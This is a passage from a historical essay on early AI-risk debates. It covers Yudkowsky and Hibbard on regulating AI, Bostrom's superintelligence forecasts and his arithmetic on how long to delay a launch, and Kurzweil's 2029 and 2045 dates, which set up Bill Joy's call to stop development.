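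His main argument used the growth of computing power, though not to calculate a date. As computers get faster, he wrote, researchers need less intelligence to build an AI, because brute force can make up for poor understanding. But working out how to make the AI Friendly takes as much intelligence as before. The gap between the two tasks widens every year, until people who could never solve the safety problem can build an AI. Eventually a lone hacker could build one, or it could happen by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after computers are fast enough for any AI, and that slowing AI research by law, but not progress in chips, would make matters worse.

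This is a better argument for urgency than the one from nanotechnology because it doesn't depend on any particular forecast coming true. But it assumes that the extra years wouldn't produce a better understanding of safety, when a decade of work might make the safety problem easier even though faster computers don't. Yudkowsky answered that a ban would also stop researchers from sharing ideas about Friendliness and give the lead to governments or factions that cared less about it.

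He also objected to regulation more specifically, because he expected a committee to enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible. Every proposal he had heard was for some "unbreakable" restraint on the AI. He thought such restraints would fail, and that an AI had to want to be Friendly. Inspectors could easily check whether a nanotechnology device encrypted its own blueprints, as Foresight Institute guidelines recommended, but not whether programmers had been honest with themselves about the goals they were giving an AI. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring programmers to write modular code, since people who didn't understand the idea would produce something that only looked right.

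He said a review board could help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. Even then, the benefit might not outweigh the trouble the board caused everyone else. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get safety right. But elsewhere in the section he considered a future in which computing is so plentiful that careless projects gain an advantage. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that future, "but not a hundred". A hundred projects would very probably include one less competent than the board, so his condition for a useful board is easiest to meet in the future he feared most.

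His view of academia had changed more than his view of governments. Eighteen months earlier he had been thinking mainly about who could help him build an AI, and academics had looked useless. Now he was also worried about what other people might build. He thought any project might be the first to succeed, and that it would be safer if its researchers already took Friendliness seriously, so he wanted academics to know about Friendly AI and approve of it. He wanted informal pressure from people who could judge a project for themselves, using test problems and lists of design features.

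"Selective support" meant choosing a technology one liked and trying to speed up its development. This was very attractive because it would do some good from the start, whereas a campaign for regulation achieves nothing until it has won enough political power. The Institute was already doing this by running its own project and trying to persuade others to adopt its ideas.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

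In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the SL4 mailing list that the Institute had made a fundamental mistake by neglecting politics. He expected researchers to have the breakthrough ideas but rich organisations to exploit them, because the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion machines, whatever computers researchers had on their desks. He thought companies would build AIs that valued profit, and governments AIs that valued political and military power. In his view, only a strong public movement, backed by a regulator that monitored AI development, could make them protect everyone's interests.

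Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it values that represented all of humanity, and would understand why they should. People who fought over whose values it got were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also expected an AI to improve itself too quickly for society to adjust gradually. If AIs were going to be ordinary products with social effects that officials could understand, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

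Yudkowsky's argument that competent people would be fair-minded is the weakest part of his case. Hibbard had warned against trusting individuals' good intentions, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence that technical understanding makes people generous. His point about accidents is stronger, because a regulator who doesn't know how to make an AI safe can't require anyone to do it.

Hibbard (2003), under the same title, argued that if intelligent machines transformed the world before the public could react, it would be too late to worry about regulation. But he expected the first such machines to be decades away, and the Singularity to come years or decades after them. He thought this would give people time to become frightened, and that they would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He agreed that regulating the experiments of 2003 would do more harm than good. He also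 doubted that outlaw projects would pull ahead of regulated ones, since they would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project might have an enormous budget.

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer on the same list, thought the two men were talking about different futures. In his view, regulation and careful peer review might work if AI improved gradually, while the Institute's arguments fitted a sudden jump better. He expected something in between and didn't find that very reassuring.

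Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely. He said no previous supporter of regulation had managed to give one. Hibbard proposed one on 29 May. Any machine that could learn and perform at least 10^15 operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, recognising happiness from faces, voices and body language. The strict version allowed only a government project to build such machines, while a milder one let private projects get licences, with inspectors working inside their design teams. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate, and treaties would set up an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programmes.

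The goal in this rule is the kind of plausible mistake that Yudkowsky had predicted regulators would make. He later pointed out that a superintelligence trained on smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. His objection to regulation hardly applies to the limit on computing power, which is a separate idea, because an inspector can count chips without knowing anything about Friendliness.

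The limit was hard to set. In 2001 Yudkowsky had reduced his estimate for human-level AI to between 10^13 and 10^14 operations per second. If he was right, a dangerous AI could have run on a machine with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power that Hibbard's inspectors would notice. Hibbard saw the problem and listed a project that needed only 10^11 operations among the surprises that could upset his scheme. A regulator would have needed the same uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power as the people forecasting dates. Hibbard didn't claim to have solved this, and said that professionals would have to refine his ideas. His case depended more on consent. He argued that anyone who respected people enough to want a safe Singularity for them should respect them enough to involve them in the decision.

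### Everyone, a majority or one group

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky (2006) sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. Some need everybody, so a single defector can ruin them. Others need a majority, perhaps of a legislature or of the world's countries. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money for a particular task.

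He considered the first kind unworkable, a restatement of the old rule about large groups of people. The second could sometimes work for people who had decades to build a movement and win, though most movements fail. He usually preferred the third, because raising even $100 million is far easier than changing global politics.

The clearest link between his target date and his neglect of politics is that a political movement takes decades. In January 2000, with a target of 2010 at the latest, he had at most ten years. That would have ruled out a political movement even if he had admired governments and thought they could write good laws. Hibbard expected intelligent machines to be decades away, so he had good reason to start one.

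But a later date alone wouldn't have changed Yudkowsky's mind. A majority can protect everyone only if the first powerful AI can't cause a catastrophe by itself and the well-behaved AIs that most people build can contain the few bad ones. Yudkowsky thought the first AI might improve so fast that no other AI would matter. In that case the outcome would depend on the group that built it, whether they finished in 2010 or 2060.

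## Nick Bostrom's forecast and the argument over waiting a year

A group that builds the first powerful AI has to decide whether to run it as soon as it works or spend longer making it safe. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued about this on the Extropians list in December 1998. Bostrom had just revised his own forecast, made in the usual way from computing trends. Some of its dates were as early as Yudkowsky's, but Bostrom didn't conclude that anyone had to hurry.

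### The forecast

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Like Good, he expected it to follow soon after human-level AI, because those machines would help design better ones.

He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, or 1.5 teraops. For the brain he used two figures. The lower was the 10^14 that Moravec had scaled up from the retina. He got the upper one by counting the signals that pass between neurons:

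10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10^17 operations per second

This treats every signal as useful. Bostrom thought the brain was very redundant, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the noise, so the true figure might be much lower. These are the dates his inputs give, next to the ones he published:

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
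|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | Start of 2004 | Start of 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | Start of 2014 | Start of 2022 | 2015–2024 |

Bostrom's dates run up to two years late, which matters little in a forecast with a twenty-year range. The dates in the lower row are probably late because he calculated them from the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10^17, which gives 2015 and 2024 exactly, but rounded it to 10^17 in the text. The 2008 in the upper row is a year late for no obvious reason.

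Bostrom's own caveats matter more. He doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, and both dates in the lower row are later than that. The upper row relies on Moravec's shortcut of imitating about a thousand neurons at a time. Bostrom admitted that programmers might learn how to do this only after simulating a whole brain neuron by neuron, in which case the first human-level machine would need the larger figure. All the dates were for the best supercomputers, and he thought AI researchers might wait up to another ten years for machines as powerful.

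For the software, Bostrom proposed copying the way the brain learns. Researchers would need to know its learning rules and its structure at birth, and he thought there might not be much to find out. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the hearing region of the brain, which then became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of cortex can learn to do what another normally does, genes probably don't specify each area's function in detail.

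Bostrom made a "wild guess" that the neuroscience would take "something like fifteen years", which meant 2012. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, which shows how quickly the field had grown but not how far it still had to go. If Moravec's figure was right, the hardware would be ready before the neuroscience, so the date of human-level AI depended on this guess rather than on the more careful hardware estimate of 2004 to 2008.

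Bostrom also had doubts about backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, because it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers later used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections, without first finding out how the brain learns.

### Ten years of postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts tracking his forecast between 1998 and 2008. By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 260 teraops. That is 7.4 doublings in just under eight years, or one every twelve to thirteen months, close to the faster of his two curves. Supercomputers had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power almost as early as Bostrom had said they might.

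In the same postscript he reported that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. This weakens one of his arguments. He had blamed AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s on weak computers and expected that obstacle to disappear, and by 2005 Blue Gene/L was fast enough by Moravec's figure. The lack of a breakthrough doesn't refute the forecast, though, since AI researchers didn't have Blue Gene/L and the neuroscience wasn't due until 2012.

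The brain estimate had also become less certain. A new project, Blue Brain, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great biological detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200 times his upper figure. If AI needed that much detail, the later dates would slip by another eight to eleven years. He regarded the new figure as a ceiling, and noted that a separate estimate based on hearing agreed with Moravec's.

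In March 2008 Bostrom wrote that he gave superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. He explained that he had deliberately called his argument a "case" for superintelligence, and that someone could also outline a case against. This matches the original paper, which called the hardware likely but the neuroscience only "not implausible". Yudkowsky had used the same trend very differently, and in 2001 thought 2025 ridiculously late.

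### The exchange of December 1998

In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that some generation would eventually have to choose between Singularity and extinction, and asked why anyone should put it off. Three months later, he and Bostrom disagreed about whether anyone could know what was objectively moral, and Yudkowsky said he would not change his position. The discussion then turned to timing, and Bostrom gave him a reason to delay.

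Bostrom was fairly sure that if postponing the Singularity for a year would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving it, people should wait. Yudkowsky said he didn't morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it came in the next thousand years or so, and that he would gladly accept a delay in exchange for better odds. But he thought delay was far more likely to make things much worse. He was in a "tearing hurry" because he believed that the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

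Bostrom agreed that the point was valid, but argued that a year or two might give people time to fine-tune the AI's goals, which would make it more likely to be moral and kind to humans. He thought "sooner is better" was a good rule of thumb with exceptions, and that the right choice would depend on circumstances such as the state of nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed most about what the extra year could achieve. Yudkowsky argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, superintelligent minds would be bound by the same reasoning, so people should leave moral obligations to them. On that view, a year spent on the AI's goals would be wasted. Bostrom replied that very intelligent people can be very wicked, and that a mind may recognise what is good without wanting to do it.

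Yudkowsky thought it was contradictory to expect a superintelligence to recognise good and bad while also wanting to build values into it. Bostrom (1998) replied on 7 December that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good" and "right" and how they intended to apply them, but would still need a reason to care. Bostrom's argument was stronger, and by the time Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, he too treated an AI's goals as something its designers could get wrong.

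### The arithmetic of a year's delay

Neither of them put numbers on the choice, but it takes only one line:

chance of success after waiting = (1 − chance of catastrophe during the year) × chance of success after the extra work

Suppose a group could launch an AI today with a 50 percent chance of a good outcome, and another year's work on the AI's goals would raise that chance to 55 percent. Suppose also that waiting carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe during the year, from either a war or a careless rival who launches first. Waiting then gives a 0.98 × 0.55 = 53.9 percent chance of a good outcome, so the group should wait. The two choices are equally good when the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.50/0.55, or about 9 percent.

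Yudkowsky's own figures give a similar result. In March 1999 he gave humanity no more than a 30 percent chance of survival. He thought a nanowar could come as early as 2003 and would realistically come before 2015. If nanowar accounts for the other 70 percent, and the danger is the same in every year from 2003 to 2015, the risk is about 9.5 percent a year. A team that finished in 2006, his most optimistic date, and then waited a year would lower its chance of success from 50 percent to 49.8 percent.

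His hurry was barely defensible in this example, and only if one accepted his view of nanotechnology. Without the risk of nanowar, it would have been very hard to defend. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, waiting a year is worthwhile if the extra work raises the chance of success from 50 percent to slightly over 50.5 percent.

This calculation doesn't use a forecast of computing power. Such a forecast may help predict when a group will face the choice, but the choice depends on how fast the group can make its AI safer and how dangerous the world is in the meantime. Binder (2021) later worked out the general rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Waiting is worthwhile until the proportional gain in safety from another year falls to the level of the background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be rational for humanity,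 and thought selfish people should accept even higher risks.

### Which technology should come first?

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it can become. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people might affect how quickly different technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against the dangers of other technologies, and called this differential technological development. For biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines and sensors before weapons.

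This is close to the "selective support" that Yudkowsky had recommended the year before, except that Bostrom was also willing to restrict nanotechnology. He thought responsible countries should limit its use and monitor it until defences were ready, press others to join them, and as a last resort use force against a country that refused.

Bostrom did agree with Yudkowsky that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other risks. It could advise on policy and design defences against nanotechnology, shortening the period in which nanotechnological weapons existed without defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless people wanted to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds. Bostrom concluded that "getting superintelligence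 early is desirable".

The conclusion doesn't depend on when either technology arrives, but it does depend on nanotechnology being dangerous, as Bostrom believed it was. He listed possible sudden causes of extinction roughly in order of probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

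The argument also leaves out what Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in 1998. If a year or two of preparation can make a superintelligence safer, getting it earlier is more dangerous. Someone could accept both this point and the argument by wanting superintelligence before nanotechnology, but no earlier than necessary. The date of nanotechnology would then matter a great deal to them.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

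Bostrom also worked out what a delay costs if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed 10^13 stars, each powering computers that perform 10^42 operations per second, and used his old upper figure of 10^17 for a simulated human mind:

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 people at a time

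Every century of delay therefore loses about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it, which is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years, by his reasoning, and a utilitarian who counts all possible future people should put safety far above every other priority.

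Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 1998, with a thousand years instead of ten million. Putting safety first doesn't settle whether to wait, because waiting can be more dangerous. Someone who fully agreed with *Astronomical Waste* but expected a war fought with nanotechnology by 2015 could still have been in a great hurry.

Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, held by people who care only about those who already exist or will exist anyway. If nobody alive will see the far future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, which is terrible but comparable to the harm done by poverty and disease. But if a Singularity or a cure for ageing might arrive soon enough, some people alive today could live for perhaps billions of years. Every year of delay would then mean that more of them die first, so someone with this view has to weigh speed against safety.

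Bostrom cited Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and Drexler as people who thought such things fairly likely within several decades, but he didn't ask readers to believe them. He argued that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody could confidently put the chance below about 1 percent, and that even a 1 percent chance of such a large benefit had enormous expected value.

### Bostrom's 2026 calculation

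Twenty-three years later, Bostrom (2026) did the calculations for the second view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. When Yudkowsky mentioned the figure of 150,000 in 1998, Bostrom told him to keep it in perspective by considering everyone who might ever live. In the 2026 paper, he left out future generations and counted only people alive now.

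Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, because people would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

That figure is startling, but few people face a choice between now and never. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall as safety work continues, and gives the best time to wait:

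best wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The present death rate, m₀, is 1/40 a year, and m₁, the rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it drops to 45 percent in the first year, which raises the chance of success from 50 percent to 55, as in the earlier example. The best wait is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19 percent and about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died.

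So even a calculation that ignores future generations can support waiting much longer than the year or two Bostrom had suggested to Yudkowsky. Adding discounting, better lives after the launch or risk aversion changes the recommended wait to between 6.7 and 11.3 years.

The results are very different when safety work is slow. The first row below is Bostrom's. The others apply his formula to someone who cares only whether humanity survives, replacing the death rate with a yearly chance of extinction from other causes. In every row, the initial risk from AI is 50 percent.

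| What people risk by waiting | Chance per year | Best wait if AI risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if it falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own deaths | 2.5% | 9.4 years | None |
| Extinction, at Yudkowsky's nanowar level | 9.5% | 3 months | None |
| Extinction | 2% | 11 years | None |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 38 years | 170 years |

When other dangers are small and progress is slow, a person who counts only the living would launch at once and accept a 50% chance of killing everyone, while a person who counts future generations would wait 170 years. The choice of ethics affects the launch date far more than any of Bostrom's refinements. He had planned to analyse the second view too, but left it for later work that he said might never get done.

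Critics focused on this omission. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, and found that the results changed greatly. In the 50 percent case, the same method lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and reduces the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

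Another reader objected to adding up years of life. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure could stand for the share of people a launch would kill. The first model would then justify killing almost 97 percent of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each. A third reader complained that Bostrom gave no probability for medicine extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this prospect would be a reason for longer waits. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if people knew that most age-related decline would soon disappear.

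The mathematician Olle Häggström made a political objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He argued that most people care about more than their own well-being, and that Bostrom didn't mention asking for their consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built a superintelligence. Hibbard had made a similar demand of the Singularity Institute in 2003.

Bostrom replied in the comments that he didn't claim the person-affecting view was correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He wanted to see what followed from it, as he had done with the opposite view in earlier papers. He also thought governments paid more attention to living citizens than to future generations. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers could easily take the result as advice. Clark (2026) covered the paper in *Import AI 445* with the headline claim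 that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

The paper does not overturn the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste*, because it answers a question that the earlier paper raised but left open. But it puts Bostrom publicly at odds with Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to ban advanced AI worldwide. In 1998, Yudkowsky himself thought delay would probably make things worse.

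Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the AI quickly and then pausing before wide use. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Progress would be rapid for weeks or months, perhaps stay good for another year, and then bring diminishing returns. Pausing too early could waste people's willingness to pause later. It could also push the work to less careful countries, or let chips improve until AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. In 2001, Yudkowsky had described a danger similar to this last one.

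Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he estimates that any such lead is currently a few months. That might cover the first burst of safety work, but would leave little time for the productive year after it unless competitors agreed to stop as well.

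## Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045, and Bill Joy's call to stop

Bostrom considers pauses of months or years, but in April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, asked people to stop developing the most dangerous new technologies altogether. Joy had become worried after talking with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, are probably the most famous in this history. However, he published 2045 too late for it to have started the early work on AI risk, and 2029 was much further away than the Singularity Institute's founders expected to wait.

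### 2029 and the Turing test

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges text with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. According to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, Kurzweil expected in 1990 that a computer would pass around 2020, and by 2005 he had moved the date to 2029. But in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil says he first predicted 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999. He had certainly settled on 2029 by 2002, when he bet money on it.

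Kurzweil therefore put the test about thirty years away in 1990 and again in 1999, a habit Charles Platt had complained about among AI enthusiasts. But Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since then, so people will be able to check his prediction.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil based his 2029 date on forecasts for both hardware and software. For the hardware, he estimated that 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, would reproduce what all the regions of the brain do. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and $1,000 computers by 2020. For the software, he expected researchers to learn the brain's methods by scanning it. Scanner resolution was doubling roughly every year, and scientists already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He thought they would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and that machines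 would match human intelligence by the end of the decade.

The 2029 date comes from Kurzweil's forecast about neuroscience, not from the computing trend. By his own figures, the hardware would be ready nine years earlier in desktop computers and almost twenty years earlier in supercomputers. Bostrom's 1998 date for human-level AI also depended on a guess about neuroscience. Scientists don't understand twice as much when a scanner shows twice as much detail, so the growth rate in Kurzweil's forecast only makes it look more rigorous than Bostrom's. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, points out that he never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with the progress of hardware.

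Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet against Kurzweil in the first of the Long Now Foundation's public long-term wagers. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Long Now's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* summarises their arguments. Kapor thought human knowledge and culture were so broad that nobody could foresee when a machine would fool a judge, or whether one ever would. Kurzweil answered that reverse-engineering the brain would make it possible. Kapor's argument is a good reason to distrust any particular year, but it doesn't show that 2029 is too early.

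The two men published the rules for their wager in April 2002, in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, and Kurzweil considers their version of the test much harder than others. In 2014, Kevin Warwick, a British professor, announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test for the first time, and Kurzweil reported that he was receiving a stream of messages about the bet. He didn't treat the bet as won, and in 2024 he still predicted that a machine would pass by 2029.

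Even under strict rules, the test is an odd measure of human-level intelligence. Kurzweil points out that a computer that could instantly solve any mathematical problem would have to hide this ability, or the judges would know it was a computer. He expects AI to be far better than the best humans in most fields by the time a computer can pass. AI could therefore transform the economy, or become dangerous, some years before he won the bet.

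Kurzweil's reputation has also made the date more persuasive. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports that he claims 86 percent accuracy for 147 predictions made since the 1990s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower. These scores are weak evidence about 2029, because a forecaster can score well by making many easy predictions.

### A billion times all human intelligence

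The 2045 date is a separate calculation. Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity is a point at which technical progress becomes so fast that people with unenhanced minds can't follow it. To find the year, he compared the computers that people would build in a year with all the brains then alive. He assumed ten billion people:

10^16 calculations per second per brain × 10^10 people = 10^26 for all of humanity

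By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by itself. He also expected the world to spend at least $10^12, or a trillion dollars, on computing each year. That is enough to make a billion purchases of $1,000:

10^9 purchases × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second

10^35 ÷ 10^26 = 10^9

Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity at 2045 because he expected the computers built that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together.

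This compares one year's computer production with a stock of brains, so it leaves out computers made in earlier years. AI Impacts notes this omission but considers it minor. If production doubles every year, all the earlier computers together have about as much computing power as the newest year's, so including them would move the date by only one year.

The billion is harder to justify. On Kurzweil's figures, each year's new computers would match all of humanity in the early 2030s. He thought this wouldn't expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the Singularity, but AI Impacts couldn't see why not. If software keeps up, as Kurzweil believed it would, people would be adding the equivalent of another ten billion minds every year, and those minds could share what they learned at electronic speed. It seems unlikely that anyone with an ordinary brain could follow the results.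 So by his own definition, which doesn't include the billion, the Singularity should arrive in the early 2030s, or whenever progress becomes too fast to follow.

The choice of multiple matters because Kurzweil's curve takes about 14 years to go from one humanity to a billion. If it rises steadily, a threshold of a thousand gives about 2036 and a threshold of a million gives about 2040. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, since something disruptive should certainly have happened by then. Someone who accepted the rest of the argument could reasonably treat 2045 as the latest date for the Singularity, but Kurzweil presents it as the date.

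Kurzweil has since lowered the increase in intelligence he predicts for 2045 but kept the year. He used to say that by then people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In 2024 he wrote that they would extend their minds "many millions-fold". Reaching a few million instead of a billion takes eight or nine fewer doublings, so the date should move several years earlier if nothing else has changed.

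### How fast the curve has to rise

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that computing power per dollar would keep growing exponentially after Moore's law ended, which he expected by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He was answering the usual objection that exponential growth always ends. He had plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the growth began long before the chip. Engineers had moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Each time one method neared its limits, another replaced it, so he expected a sixth to follow integrated circuits.

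This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the trend must stop when transistors stop shrinking. It is weaker as a reason to expect the trend to continue until 2045, because four successful replacements don't guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil compared technology to a gas. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a whole gas very accurately, even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule, and he thought technology as a whole was predictable in the same way, even though individual projects were not. But progress in computing depends on investment, and chip makers could decide that the next factory isn't worth its cost.

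The date also needs more than a continued trend. Kurzweil found that the doubling time had itself fallen, from three years in the early twentieth century to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and then to one. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020. To reach 10^26 takes another 33.2 doublings, and the result depends on how long each one takes:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Year in which $1,000 buys 10^26 |
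|---|---|---|
| 9 months | The pace needed to reach 2045 | 2045 |
| 12 months | Kurzweil's estimate in 2005 | 2053 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's estimate in 2024 | 2064 |

The forecast therefore works only if computing improves faster and faster, but the improvement has slowed since 2005. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000. He nevertheless concluded that the world had "kept on schedule for the Singularity". Higher spending could make up part of the difference, but a tenfold increase in budget adds only 3.3 doublings, equal to a little over four years of progress at the current pace.

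Other critics thought Kurzweil had chosen his trends selectively. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, on the website LessWrong, says that many technologies have broken his law of accelerating returns and that he doesn't mention them. Commenters gave examples including nuclear power, construction costs and aircraft, whose speed record dated from 1976. One commenter accused Kurzweil of making solar power look exponential by counting installed panels instead of the cost of the electricity. Another replied that solar energy per dollar had been doubling, though only about once a decade.

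Kurzweil answers that the law applies to information technologies, and that these will eventually include everything important. The objection about aircraft matters little for 2045, because that calculation uses only computing power and spending. It is a bigger problem for 2029, which depends on brain science improving as reliably as chips have. A few years of better scanners are weak evidence for that.

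### What Kurzweil gave the early AI risk work

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), which calculated a date of 2045, appeared when the Singularity Institute was already five years old. The 2029 forecast came out early enough to influence the founders, but there is no sign that it did. Yudkowsky had calculated his own date in 1996, three years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he took the target in his plan from nanotechnology. By January 2001 he thought 2025 was ridiculously late. Kurzweil's later dates would have made the problem seem less urgent to someone who expected a Singularity around 2008.

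Kurzweil took ideas that a small circle had discussed for years and presented them to a much larger public. In his 2001 essay he credited Good with the intelligence explosion and Vinge with the Singularity, and Moravec and Max More were among the people who checked the science in his 2005 book.

Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, so that the new intelligence would still represent human civilisation. He thought superhuman minds would probably seem to unenhanced humans like "transcendent servants", and that looking after people would take a trivial part of their power. Someone who believed this would have little reason to rush to make AI safe before 2029.

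Kurzweil's formal ties to the Institute began after its founding, so they don't explain why it was founded. He helped it launch the Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford University in 2006, and later served as one of its directors. His involvement probably brought the Institute a wider audience.

The publicity may also have put some people off. The LessWrong reviewer applauded Kurzweil for bringing transhumanist ideas into mainstream culture but wasn't sure that his effect was good on balance. Kurzweil's writing and public persona were among the main reasons the reviewer didn't take such ideas seriously for a long time. A reader had similarly dismissed the Singularity after seeing an encyclopedia article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs. Both became interested in the subject despite him, though two people are a small sample.

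The clearest effect of the 1999 book was on Bill Joy.

### Joy's 2030

In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument about whether people would merge with robots. Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book, and after reading it Joy was sure that it understated the dangers.

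One passage in the book particularly troubled Joy. It argued that people might come to depend on machines so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide. He learned only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument deserved an answer. He then read Moravec's *Robot* and found it supported Kaczynski's argument surprisingly well.

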